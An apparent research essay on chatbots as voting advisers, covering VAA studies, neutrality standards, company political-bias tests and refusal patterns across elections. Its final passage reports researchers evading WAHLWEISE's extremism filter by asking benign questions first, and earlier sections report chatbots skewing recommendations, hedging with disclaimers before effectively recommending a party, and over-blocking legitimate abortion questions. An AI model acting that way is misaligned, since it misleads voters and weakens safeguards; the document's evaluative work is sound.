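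None of these surveys counts the voters who asked a chatbot which party to vote for and were told. That number may be much smaller, since ChatGPT almost never named a choice outright for the Americans in the Algorithms+Elections Project. But a persistent user can get a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who consulted Claude about the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, so she asked Claude to find respected progressive groups and help her work out strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the city council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not.

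People can also get AI advice without opening a chatbot. In *Veelstemmig*, their report on the 2025 Dutch election study, Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues mention that Google misinformed voters about party programmes when they searched for voting advice. A survey question about chatbots could easily miss those voters.

The election study's breakdown of campaign media covers television, radio, newspapers, news sites and social media, but not chatbots. In the same study, 55 percent of respondents had filled in a VAA, down from 62 percent in 2023 but above the 50 percent of 2021, so the recent drop hardly suggests that chatbots are replacing VAAs. *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (van de Koppel, 2026), a survey of 4,948 eligible voters conducted for the interior ministry, found that 63 percent had seen, heard or read something from a VAA. That survey had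 no question about AI either.

### Who uses VAAs, and who might use chatbots instead

VAAs tend to reach the voters who need them least. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, combined post-election surveys from 48 elections in 15 countries. In the most recent elections, use ranged from 20 percent in Switzerland to 68 percent in Finland, and it was generally higher where more parties competed. A 60-year-old was about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old. People with only primary education were also about 20 points less likely to use one than people with higher education, and people with low interest in politics were about 15 points less likely than those with high interest.

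Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to reach a broader public because people already have them in everyday apps and can ask questions in their own words instead of filling in a questionnaire. This is plausible but untested. The Dutch survey suggests that chatbots, too, appeal mostly to the young, and AlgoSoc does not break down its results by education or political interest.

### What VAAs do to turnout, knowledge and vote choice

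Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. People who used these applications had 1.87 times the odds of voting and 1.44 times the odds of changing their party, compared with non-users. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 78 percent of non-users vote, 87 percent of users do. If 30 percent of non-users change party, 38 percent of users do.

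Many of these studies compare people who chose to use a VAA with people who did not, and the first group was more interested in politics to begin with. Experiments avoid this problem by letting chance decide who gets the VAA or an invitation to use it. In the experiments, the odds ratio was 1.04 for turnout and 1.24 for vote choice. With the same starting points, turnout would rise from 78 to 79 percent and party changes from 30 to 35 percent. Both results are compatible with no effect at all. (The paper's introduction seems to have swapped the two confidence intervals, but both include 1 either way.)

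The figure for vote choice also doesn't measure how many people follow the advice. It counts any change of party, even to one the VAA didn't recommend, and misses wavering voters who stayed with their party because the VAA confirmed their choice.

The pooled effect on knowledge was small, a partial correlation of 0.09, and was based on only four studies. *Do Online Voter Guides Empower Citizens?*, which reports a field experiment with over 1,000 Germans before the 2017 election, also advises caution about the supposed effects on turnout and vote choice.

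Smartvote arrived in different Swiss cantons at different times, and *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) used these differences to estimate its effects from real election results. Turnout did not change, but voters split their ballots more often, selecting individual candidates instead of a whole party. No particular party seemed to benefit.

### Experiments with chatbots

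Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi ran three experiments on a chatbot built for voting advice and published them in *PNAS* in December 2025. Macdonald (2026) describes the study for the University of Toronto, where Sevi works. Nearly 2,900 people took part, all of them under 35 and without a party affiliation. About 2,000 of them were in the third experiment, which took place close to the 2024 American election. The chatbot talked with each participant about the issues that mattered to them and drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

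Participants' understanding of where the parties stood improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues the participants cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. There was little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suggests that polarisation may have put young Americans off both parties, and thinks repeating the study in Canada might give a different result.

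The number of parties could matter as much as polarisation. An American who learns that her party disagrees with her on housing has only one other major party to consider, and it may be much further from her views on everything else. A Dutch voter in the same position can switch to a similar party without giving up much on other issues. The small effect on vote choice may therefore not hold in multiparty elections. The experiments also tested a tool that draws on party documents and is designed to be neutral, so they do not show how people respond when a general-purpose chatbot confidently recommends the wrong party.

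Users seem ready to trust such tools. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, also for the 2024 election. People who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased and reported a stronger intention to vote. If people trusted a general-purpose chatbot as much, they would also be more likely to follow its mistaken advice.

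Chatbots can change political preferences when instructed to. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarises a study of more than 2,000 participants in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The scale measured how people rated the candidates, so a shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of them changed their vote. A chatbot that gives voting advice has no instruction to persuade, but it names a party and argues for it at the voter's request, so its effect could be smaller or larger than in these experiments.

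### Would voters be better off following the advice?

The strongest argument for chatbot advice comes from the German study. Atkinson and Saproza compared how closely voters' views on taxes, immigration and climate policy matched those of the party Gemini recommended and those of the party they had voted for.

| Result of following Gemini's advice | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Closer to their party on the three issues | just over 50% |
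| No change, because they had already voted for the recommended party | just over a third |
| Further from their party | just over 12% |

The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on a single issue of the highest importance, measured on an 11-point scale. It was 43 percent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Older voters also gained more, although in the Dutch survey they were the least likely to ask for advice.

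These gains are hypothetical, since nobody in the survey received the advice. The comparison also favours Gemini, which had to consider only the three issues on which the researchers measured its advice, while the voters had also thought about other issues, the candidates and possible coalitions. Any adviser that matched people competently on the three issues would do well. The city-block benchmark, for example, could not have moved any voter to a more distant party, because it always picks the closest one.

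The largest gains went to people who had voted for the BSW or Die Linke. Gemini hardly ever recommended either party, so for most of these voters the "improvement" meant switching to another party. Someone who chose the BSW because it opposed sending weapons to Ukraine would count as better off with a party closer to her on taxes. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that people choose a party for many reasons beyond the three issues. Their results are good evidence that Gemini can use the views it receives, but weaker evidence that voters would have been happier with the party it recommended.

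### From individual mistakes to party shares

Advice can improve the match for most individual voters and still distort the overall result. The size of the distortion depends on three numbers: the share of voters who receive a recommendation ($u$), the share of those who follow it ($f$), and the share of recommendations that wrongly go to a particular party, after subtracting any that the party wrongly loses ($b$). If followers would otherwise have voted for their benchmark match, the party's share of the vote rises by

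$$\Delta = u \times f \times b$$

The following table uses invented numbers for an election with 10 million votes and 150 seats, roughly the size of a Dutch election.

| Scenario | Receive a recommendation | Follow it | Wrongly sent to party A | Extra votes for A | Gain in vote share | Gain in seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 points | almost none |
| Middle | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 |
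| High | 13% | 40% | 25% | 130,000 | 1.3 points | 2 |

In the middle scenario, 500,000 people receive a recommendation, 100,000 follow it, and 20,000 of those vote for party A by mistake. The range for mistakes is realistic, since the excess was about 10 percent of recommendations for the AfD in the German study and about 23 percent for the PVV in the Dutch test. The share who follow the advice is the least certain number. The experiments on VAAs suggest it is low but can't rule out a larger effect, and a voter who types in her own question may be more willing to act on the answer.

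All three scenarios assume that the mistakes favour the same party. If each of the 20,000 mistakes in the middle scenario were instead equally likely to move a vote from party A to party B or from B to A, about 10,000 votes would wrongly move in each direction. The difference would typically be around 140 votes, the square root of 20,000, so the result would hardly change even though the individual voters would be just as badly advised.

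The gap between one-sided and random mistakes grows with the number of users. With four times as many users, mistakes that all favour A would give it 80,000 extra votes instead of 20,000, while the typical imbalance from random mistakes would only double, to about 280 votes. Bad advice from friends and relatives is closer to the random case, because they favour different parties. But millions of people may use the same few chatbots, and the Dutch test found that those chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

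The formula applies to VAAs too. More than half of Dutch voters fill one in, so a small tilt in a popular VAA could move more votes than a large tilt in a chatbot that few people ask for voting advice.

Voters may be especially likely to follow a chatbot's mistaken recommendation if it names a party within their own bloc. Huijsmans and colleagues found that Dutch voters mostly considered a few ideologically related parties, and that most switching between parties happened within these groups. About 40 percent made their choice in the last few days or on election day. A right-wing voter hesitating between JA21 and the PVV two days before the election might well let a chatbot decide, but she would probably ignore a recommendation to vote for GroenLinks-PvdA.

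Such mistakes would not change the balance between left and right, but they can still affect which party finishes first or whether a small party wins seats. In the 2025 Dutch election, D66 finished about 0.3 percentage points ahead of the PVV, not much more than party A's gain in the middle scenario. In Germany, the BSW won no seats in February 2025 because it missed the 5 percent threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes out of almost 50 million. Scaled up to the German electorate, even the low scenario would give a party in that position about half the votes it needed to reach the threshold.

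## What neutrality can mean with many parties

A chatbot that recommends the PVV to voters who hold exactly the CDA's views is not neutral in any ordinary sense, but it is harder to define what a neutral chatbot would do. It might name all parties equally often, or in proportion to their support. It might give each voter the best match under a published rule, or try to be equally accurate for every party's voters. It might also describe the parties without ranking them, or refuse to give advice. There are good arguments for each of these six standards, but they conflict.

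### Equal shares and proportional shares

Equal naming is the easiest standard to check, because an auditor needs only a list of the recommendations. It also prevents fame from putting small and new parties at a disadvantage, much as ballot papers print every party's name in the same type.

The objection is that voters do not divide equally among the parties. Suppose 40 percent of a chatbot's users match party A, 30 percent party B, 20 percent party C and 10 percent party D. Under equal naming, each party gets 25 percent of the recommendations. That is 15 points too few for A's voters and 5 too few for B's, so the chatbot has to misdirect at least 20 percent of its users. With $n$ parties and benchmark shares $q_j$, the minimum is

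$$M = \sum_j \max\left(q_j - \tfrac{1}{n},\, 0\right)$$

Equal naming also rewards parties for splitting. If party D split into two parties with the same programme, each would get a fifth of the recommendations, and the share going to D's politicians would rise from 25 to 40 percent without their persuading any more voters.

An accurate chatbot would not name all parties equally often when advising real voters. It makes more sense to expect that in a test with the same number of profiles for each party, such as the Dutch regulator's.

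Proportional naming has precedents in how some countries treat parties during campaigns. German law, for example, lets public bodies vary what they offer parties according to each party's importance, which they judge partly by earlier election results. A chatbot that followed this standard would give the largest party more exposure than one with a few thousand supporters.

However, the standard favours parties that are already established. Tisza had never stood in a Hungarian parliamentary election before 2026, so a standard based on past results would have given it no recommendations. Using polls would have corrected that, but a chatbot that follows the polls also amplifies them. A party's share of the vote also differs from the share of voters it fits best. In the German study by Atkinson and Saproza, the AfD was the benchmark match for about 19 percent of respondents but had won the votes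 of just under 15 percent. If a chatbot had limited its AfD recommendations to the party's vote share, it could not have recommended the party to about a fifth of the voters it fitted best.

Both standards also concern totals, so a chatbot can meet either one while ignoring the individual voter. The table shows four ways of giving advice in the example with parties A to D.

| Adviser | Share of recommendations (A, B, C, D) | Hit rate for each party's voters (A, B, C, D) | Right overall |
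|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the match | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 100% each | 100% |
| Names parties equally, with as few errors as possible | 25% each | 63, 83, 100, 100% | 80% |
| Picks at random with equal chances | 25% each | 25% each | 25% |
| Picks at random in proportion to support | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 30% |

Picking at random with equal chances satisfies both equal naming and equal accuracy, and it is worthless as advice.

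### Publishing the matching rule

A published matching rule uses a voter's own answers to determine which party to recommend, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The rule applies equally to a party with three seats and one with thirty.

But a developer can publish a matching rule and still have chosen it to help a party. Berdoz and colleagues treat the matching rule as one of the settings someone could manipulate. In their Swiss data, The Centre did much better under Euclidean distance than under a simple count of agreements. A developer who wanted to help The Centre could choose the Euclidean rule, publish the formula and describe the tool as transparent.

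There is also a mathematical obstacle. Flanigan and Volić explain Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 for elections in which voters rank at least three candidates. It applies equally to a single voter if each issue ranks the parties by how close they are to her. No rule that combines such rankings into an overall ranking can always satisfy these three conditions:

- No single issue dictates the result whatever the other issues say.
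- If one party is closer than another on every issue, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two parties depends only on how the issues rank those two, so a third party makes no difference.

The example in the opening section, with eleven issues and four parties, shows how a sensible rule can break the last condition. B narrowly beat A on points, and D came last. If D withdraws, each issue gives two points to the closest remaining party and one to the next, and A wins with 13 points to B's 10. The voter's recommended party changes even though she, A and B have not changed their views.

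City-block distance avoids this problem because it uses the size of each gap as well as the order of the parties. D's withdrawal would not change the voter's distance to A or B. But the developer has to assume that one step of disagreement on asylum counts as much as one step on Sunday closing, unless the user sets different issue weights. That is a judgement about what matters to a voter, and publishing the rule makes it visible without removing it.

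### Equal accuracy for every party's voters

Peters and colleagues argue that political information should serve all citizens fairly and reliably, and that a high average can hide worse treatment of some parties. They call this standard even-handedness and apply it to answers about party positions, but it also applies to recommendations.

If a chatbot gives the right advice to 90 percent of the voters who match A, B or C and to 10 percent of those who match D, its overall accuracy is

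$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Nine in ten of D's voters get the wrong party, yet the overall accuracy of 82 percent looks respectable. A smaller neglected party affects the average less, so if D's voters made up 2 percent of users, overall accuracy would be above 88 percent.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, makes neglect of a party easier to see. Peters and colleagues use one to combine a model's scores across different kinds of evidence, so that one weak score lowers the result sharply. The geometric mean of the four hit rates here is about 52 percent, and it would fall to zero if the chatbot never recognised a voter of D. When Peters and colleagues compare individual parties, they focus on gaps of at least 20 points between the best and worst scores. They describe this cutoff as a convenience for reporting, and it would miss a party at 75 percent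 when the others are at 90.

The main difficulty with equal accuracy is that some parties' voters are harder to identify. Suppose a chatbot recognises every voter of A and B, but C and D are so alike that it cannot distinguish their voters by what they type. It is most accurate if it recommends C to all voters of C and D, which gives 90 percent of all users the right party but none of D's voters. If it tossed a coin between C and D, each party's voters would have a 50 percent chance of getting the right one. Overall accuracy would fall to 85 percent, and D would receive 15 percent of recommendations although it is the right party for only 10 percent of users. To make accuracy fully equal, the chatbot would also have to give half the voters of A and B wrong advice, which would help nobody.

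A minimum hit rate for each party is therefore more sensible than strict equality. When two parties are nearly alike, the chatbot can name both or ask another question, as StemWijzer does with its shootout.

### Describing the parties, or declining to advise

A chatbot that describes the parties' positions leaves the choice to the voter. Peters and colleagues base their standard for such descriptions, "Epistemic Modesty", on citizens' ability to form and revise their own beliefs. A model meets this standard if it reports the evidence accurately, neither praises nor condemns the party, and expresses only as much certainty as the evidence supports.

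Dutch local politicians broadly favour descriptions of this kind. Van Veggel and colleagues conducted 20 interviews in two large municipalities about adding explanations to VAAs. The interviewees broadly supported definitions of difficult words, accounts of current policy, party positions, and summaries of arguments for and against. Roughly half of the politicians stressed that developers could summarise what the parties say but should not judge how good an argument is.

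Even a summary without judgements has to leave things out. A reply covering 15 parties on 30 statements would contain 450 positions, too many to read in a chat. The chatbot has to choose some parties and issues, and it may choose the best-known ones. The interviewers showed the politicians a format from an earlier experiment, in which researchers picked the two or three most common arguments from the parties' statements and removed the parties' names. If only the SGP opposes Sunday shopping on religious grounds, such a summary would omit its argument. A voter who shares those reasons would not learn that a party holds them, even if everything in the summary were fair.

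If a chatbot gives no advice, it cannot recommend the wrong party. Van Veggel and colleagues describe a German prototype by Dieing that intercepts requests for a vote recommendation and returns a fixed reply. But voters who would have learned something from a recommendation lose that chance. In the German study, people with little interest in politics stood to gain most from a recommendation, and they may be the least likely to look for help elsewhere. Refusal is neutral only if the chatbot refuses all voters alike.

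### What a match assumes about democracy

A voting advice application (VAA) can treat every party fairly and still favour one view of what elections are for. In *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory*, Anderson and Fossen distinguish non-partisanship from neutrality. Non-partisanship means not favouring any party. Neutrality would also require taking no position on how democracy should work. They think VAAs may be non-partisan but cannot be neutral.

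Matching questionnaires usually rest on the assumption that voters know which policies they want and lack only information about the parties. Anderson and Fossen's *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?* (2014) connects this assumption with the social choice view of democracy, in which elections add up preferences people already have. Deliberative democrats think people should first test their preferences against other people's reasons, and perhaps change them. A voting advice application whose makers also use it as an opinion poll discourages this, because users who changed their minds while answering would spoil the data.

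Other theorists, known as agonists, worry that voters too readily accept the parties' and the media's choice of issues. Before the Dutch election of 2006, an anarchist collective made its own VAA, the "stemijzer" (roughly "voting crowbar"), a play on StemWijzer. *Electoral Dioramas* (Fossen and van den Brink, 2015) reports that it asked about issues the mainstream VAAs left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport.

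Matching by policy also suits the view that members of parliament are delegates, who should carry out their voters' wishes, better than the view that they are trustees, who should use their own judgement. A voter choosing a trustee has good reason to care more about competence, values and whether she trusts the candidate than about policies.

Fossen and van den Brink compare a VAA to a diorama, a scene somebody has arranged, and reject the comparison with a mirror. Their example is EU Profiler, a VAA for the 2009 European election. It placed users on a map with European integration as one of its two axes. Parties talked about integration a great deal, but the European Parliament had little formal power over it. By giving integration an axis, the developers in effect advised voters to take it into account.

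Some VAA makers accept much of this criticism. Fossen and van den Brink quote the makers of a Belgian VAA, who admit that their choices are "inevitably subjective" and that the result reflects only one aspect of a voter's world. A developer of Choose4Greece, another VAA, writes that no matching algorithm can capture everything that motivates voters. Fossen and van den Brink think this openness helps, provided the makers explain what they have left out and why.

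Another problem follows from their argument, and it is more serious for chatbots than for VAAs. They distinguish an observer, who describes how voters behave, from an adviser, who helps one person decide. A correlation that is useful to the observer may give the person being advised no reason to act on it. Suppose most people who want strict asylum rules vote for the PVV. A language model trained on text about such people may correctly predict that a voter with this view will choose the PVV. But that prediction gives her no reason to choose the PVV if the SGP shares all her views, including the one on asylum.

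But none of these theories justifies the concentration in the Dutch test. A trustee theorist would want the chatbot to ask about trust and leadership, and a deliberative democrat would want it to present arguments. Neither would have any reason to want it to send most right-wing voters to one party based on their policy views.

### Wasted votes and coalitions

Fossen and van den Brink list leadership, political style and past performance among the things a policy questionnaire leaves out. Such a questionnaire also leaves out a party's chances of winning seats, which matter to tactical voters, who choose a party other than their favourite because their vote is likely to achieve more there.

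How much this matters depends on the electoral system. *PoliticalSim* (2026) simulated elections with language models as voters and included a hint about tactical voting in the prompt. When seven candidates competed for one seat, it warned voters that a vote for "a hopeless candidate" might be wasted, but left the choice to them. When parties competed for five seats under proportional representation, it told voters that few votes are wasted.

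That reassurance can be misleading. The simulation used the D'Hondt method, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the parties with the largest results. Suppose seven parties compete for five seats and win 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 8 and 5 percent of the vote. The five largest results are 30, 20, 15, 15 and 12, so the biggest party gets two seats and the next three get one each. The other three parties get nothing, although 23 percent of voters chose them. If there were 150 seats, as in the Dutch parliament, all seven parties would be represented.

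The case for mentioning a party's chances is strongest where the electoral threshold is high, as in Germany, where it kept the BSW out of parliament in 2025. If a German voter's best match is polling at 2 percent and her second choice is nearly as good, she would probably want to know about the threshold. An adviser who doesn't mention it is in effect recommending that she vote for her best match whatever the consequences.

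Warning voters that a party might miss the threshold can also change the result. Suppose a party is on course for 5.2 percent, and 13 percent of its voters ask a chatbot that gives them all this warning. If 40 percent of those voters switch, the party loses about one voter in twenty and ends up with 4.9 percent and no seats, instead of entering parliament. New parties are the most exposed, because they have no earlier result to suggest that they can pass the threshold.

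Coalitions raise a similar question. Several of the largest Dutch parties had ruled out governing with the PVV before the 2025 election. A voter who wants strict asylum rules might therefore choose a party with a better chance of entering government, or she might vote for the PVV to make it harder to exclude. A chatbot can report the parties' statements, but her choice depends on what she wants her vote to achieve.

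The most defensible approach is to keep policy fit separate from tactics. The chatbot would first name the party that best fits the voter's views, then separately give the threshold, recent polls and any coalition promises, each with its date. It would choose a party tactically only if the voter asked, as the Los Angeles voter Taylor did when she wanted Claude's help to keep a Republican out of office. This is not perfectly neutral either, since it puts policy first. But if the chatbot combined policy and tactics in one recommendation, the voter could not tell whether it had dropped a party because of its programme or its polls.

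Tactical considerations do not justify the concentrated advice in earlier tests. The CDA, which the Dutch chatbots neglected, was in no danger of missing the electoral threshold. In Hungary, ChatGPT favored DK over Tisza, although Tisza had a far better chance of winning seats.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Both companies publish tests of whether their models treat political views fairly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts, which compares a model's replies to two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health care policies. The test used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories.

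Another language model grades each pair of replies on whether both are equally detailed, helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but it agreed with GPT-5's grades 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time.

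Anthropic was still using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories or to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

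OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic follow a five-step scale: emotionally charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering perspectives unequally, and refusing without good reason. It combines its ratings into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. GPT-5's scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, and strongly charged liberal questions caused the most bias.

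OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, still refers readers to the 2025 evaluation and repeats the aim of keeping ChatGPT politically neutral.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Those replies include recipes, code and everything else people ask for, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in voting advice. If one reply in 100,000 recommended a party in a multiparty election, all of those recommendations could name the wrong party and the overall share of biased replies could still be below 0.01 percent.

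### Could opposing pairs reveal a neglected party?

Tests that compare two political sides can detect some kinds of unfair voting advice. A model would do badly if it helped left-wing voters but refused right-wing ones, or if it wrote enthusiastically about one side's parties and grudgingly about the other's.

Anthropic's three criteria would not detect the vacuum cleaner effect. Suppose a test pairs a left-wing and a right-wing Dutch voter who each ask which party to vote for. The chatbot recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to the first and the PVV to the second, with equally detailed and courteous explanations, and tells each that the other side sees things differently. These replies would score very well even if the voters' best matches were the Socialist Party and the SGP, because the grader compares the replies only with each other and has no benchmark for which party best matches each voter.

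Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of political bias can serve their intended purpose without showing whether a chatbot treats many parties neutrally. Anthropic notes that its test focused on American politics and did not assess other countries, and the task types it lists do not include voting advice. OpenAI started with American English and took many of its topics from the main American parties' platforms. It reports that early results show similar kinds of bias in other regions, but this doesn't show whether the test covers all the parties there. OpenAI's test also left out web search, which can change the party a chatbot recommends.

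Some parties don't fit on a single liberal–conservative scale. The BSW, for example, mixes left-wing and right-wing positions, so neither the liberal nor the conservative side represents it. Anthropic trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, but a model could meet that aim and still favour one party near the middle. In Barmettler's Swiss tests, Claude's answers agreed most with the Green Liberals on both the questionnaire and the ballot proposals. That finding concerns Claude's answers, not its advice to voters, but a test with only two sides would be unlikely to reveal such a preference.

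Unequal coverage is the closest of the five faults OpenAI tests for to a check for missing parties, because it includes omitting legitimate perspectives, however many there are. A grader with a list of all the parties and their positions could check for this fault in answers about a Dutch election. Without such a list, the grading model may miss the same small parties as the model it is grading.

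Adding more pairs of parties would help only partly. With ten parties, the model would need to write only ten replies per topic, one for each party, but the grader would have 45 pairs to compare. A model with a 95 percent chance of passing each comparison would pass all 45 only about 10 percent of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Similarly, Anthropic says that the more dimensions its own test includes, the less likely models are to count as even-handed.

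Even 45 pairs could miss the problem if the prompts named the parties. A model may write as good an essay for the SGP as for the PVV when asked, yet never mention the SGP when a voter describes the SGP's programme. A test can detect this only if the prompt gives the voter's views without naming the party and the grader knows which party those views match.

Such a test could be small. With 20 voter profiles for each of ten parties, it would take 200 prompts, fewer than half as many as OpenAI's evaluation uses. The chatbot would get about 18 of 20 profiles right for a party with a true hit rate of 90 percent, and about two for a party with a rate of 10 percent, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 90 versus 75 percent, would take a few hundred profiles per party. The company would also have to publish the hit rate for every party, because an average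 would hide a low rate for any one of them.

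## Refusals, specialised tools and legal duties

Refusing to give voting advice prevents bad advice but doesn't fix its causes. The model still has little information about small parties and still estimates voters' political positions only roughly. Refusal works better the more consistently chatbots apply it.

### Who gets a refusal

The providers' public commitments are fairly general. OpenAI's page on the 2026 elections repeats its aim of keeping ChatGPT politically neutral, and Google announced in 2024 that Gemini would decline many questions about elections. Providers have also said they take measures to prevent voting advice, but the Dutch regulator found that these measures often fail. Providers also have a reason to avoid refusing too much, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias count refusals against a model.

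How often chatbots refuse depends heavily on the chatbot and the question. Most nearly always refused in the Spanish test, while all gave advice in the Welsh one.

In the Japanese experiment, Miyazaki and Hall found that GPT-5 Mini refused 55 percent of voters who gave no policy view, 21 percent of those with a right-leaning view and 16 percent of those with a left-leaning one. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 66 percent of voters without a view and almost nobody else. GPT-4o Mini refused 0.5 percent of all requests, and Grok refused none.

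These refusals mostly prevent chatbots from recommending a party to voters who state no view. But the recommendations concentrated on the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) when voters did state a view, which is when the chatbots were most willing to answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed this pattern most strongly. With search off, it answered every voter who stated a view and refused every voter who didn't, although only four profiles had no view. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 requests with search off, but with search on it answered at least two thirds of the voters who stated a view. A company that tested only one search setting would be misled about the other.

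GPT-5 Mini's higher refusal rate for right-leaning voters comes mainly from two immigration issues. It refused to advise 38 percent of those who wanted to limit foreign workers and 37 percent of those who wanted stricter rules on permanent residency. On the other ten issues, its refusal rate for right-leaning views averaged about 18 percent, close to the overall rate for left-leaning views. It recommended the Liberal Democratic Party to about three quarters of the voters who wanted more foreign workers, so it refused at most about a quarter of them.

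Uneven refusals can reduce a party's share of recommendations even when every recommendation is correct. Suppose parties A and B have equally many voters among a chatbot's users, and the chatbot refuses to advise 38 percent of A's voters and 16 percent of B's. For every 100 voters of each party, it recommends A 62 times and B 84 times, so A gets 42 percent of the recommendations instead of 50.

### Disclaimers followed by a ranking

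The Japanese figures probably overstate how many voters got no guidance. Miyazaki and Hall told the models to write the party's name on the first line, and counted an answer as a refusal if that line named no party. A chatbot could decline on the first line but still discuss which parties suited the voter later in its answer.

Chatbots did much the same in the Hungarian test. Liberties reports that Gemini explicitly recommended Fidesz to voters with Fidesz's views but gave voters with Tisza's views a detailed analysis instead. ChatGPT gave both groups a detailed analysis. Some of these analyses began with a statement that the chatbot could not decide for the user. An analysis that then names DK as the user's closest match is still effectively a recommendation.

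Gemini's caution was uneven. It directly recommended Fidesz, the governing party, to that party's voters, but gave indirect, unclear advice to voters of Tisza, the main challenger. It may have hedged when the match was less certain, since it identified Fidesz's profile far more reliably than Tisza's.

Simon argues that careful wording at the start may make the rest of an answer seem more trustworthy. This is plausible, but the Hungarian researchers studied only the chatbots' answers, not how readers responded to them. An experiment could test it by showing the same wrong recommendation to two random groups of voters, with a disclaimer for only one group.

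### Chatbots built on party programmes

Some developers have tried to give chatbots better information. Wahl.Chat launched a few weeks before the German election of February 2025 to answer questions about the parties' plans. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers.

In a typical version, the developers cut each party's manifesto into short passages, and a program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks about the SPD's rent policy, the program converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. The language model then writes an answer from those passages. Wahl.Chat used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, linked its answers to their sources, and got current information from the search service Perplexity.

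This approach addresses missing and outdated knowledge. If the program searches each party's manifesto separately, it is as likely to answer accurately about a party founded last year as about one founded a century ago. The approach helps less when a chatbot has the parties' positions right but matches voters to parties badly.

Dormuth and colleagues tested Wahl.Chat and a similar tool, WAHLWEISE, which ran on Meta's Llama model. They asked each tool where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two wordings, which made 380 questions per tool. The first wording offered three answers for the party's position: neutral, in favour or against. The second offered only two: agreed or did not agree.

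Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' official positions in 25 percent of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54 percent. Most of Wahl.Chat's differences were mild, such as reporting a party as neutral when it had agreed. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the official position in 5.5 percent of cases (21 of 380).

Errors of this size could still change a match. Under Wahl-O-Mat's rule, a voter who shares all of a party's answers scores 2 points on each of 38 statements, or 76 in total. With Wahl.Chat's average error rates, the party would lose both points on about two statements and one point on about seven. Its score would drop by nearly 12 points, and its match would fall from 100 percent to about 85 percent. Another party could overtake it if the tool reported that party's positions more accurately. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the official position in 32 percent of cases for the Greens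 and 21 percent for the AfD.

Some of the mild differences may not be errors by Wahl.Chat, because a tool that has only the manifesto is correct to report no clear position on an issue the manifesto doesn't cover.

WAHLWEISE's errors are harder to excuse. It cast doubt on the SPD's support for further military aid to Ukraine, although the party's manifesto endorsed this explicitly and an SPD chancellor was providing the aid at the time. Its answers also depended on the wording of the question. Of the 190 combinations of party and statement, 99 changed from "agree" or "neutral" to "disagree" when the question no longer offered a neutral option, and none changed the other way. (The researchers counted refusals and answers that cited missing context as neutral.)

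Filters can also be crude. WAHLWEISE blocked questions about the Wahl-O-Mat statement on abortion for every party, although abortion is a legitimate subject for any voter to ask about. When Dormuth and colleagues asked about 54 terms connected with extremism, it blocked 43. They got past the filter for all 43 by first asking about education and digitisation, then asking which party best represented the values behind the term. In one case, WAHLWEISE named the liberal FDP as the party closest to a neo-Nazi group, partly because it associated the FDP with "free thinking". A general chatbot that blocked only the words "Who should I vote for?" would be as easy to get around.

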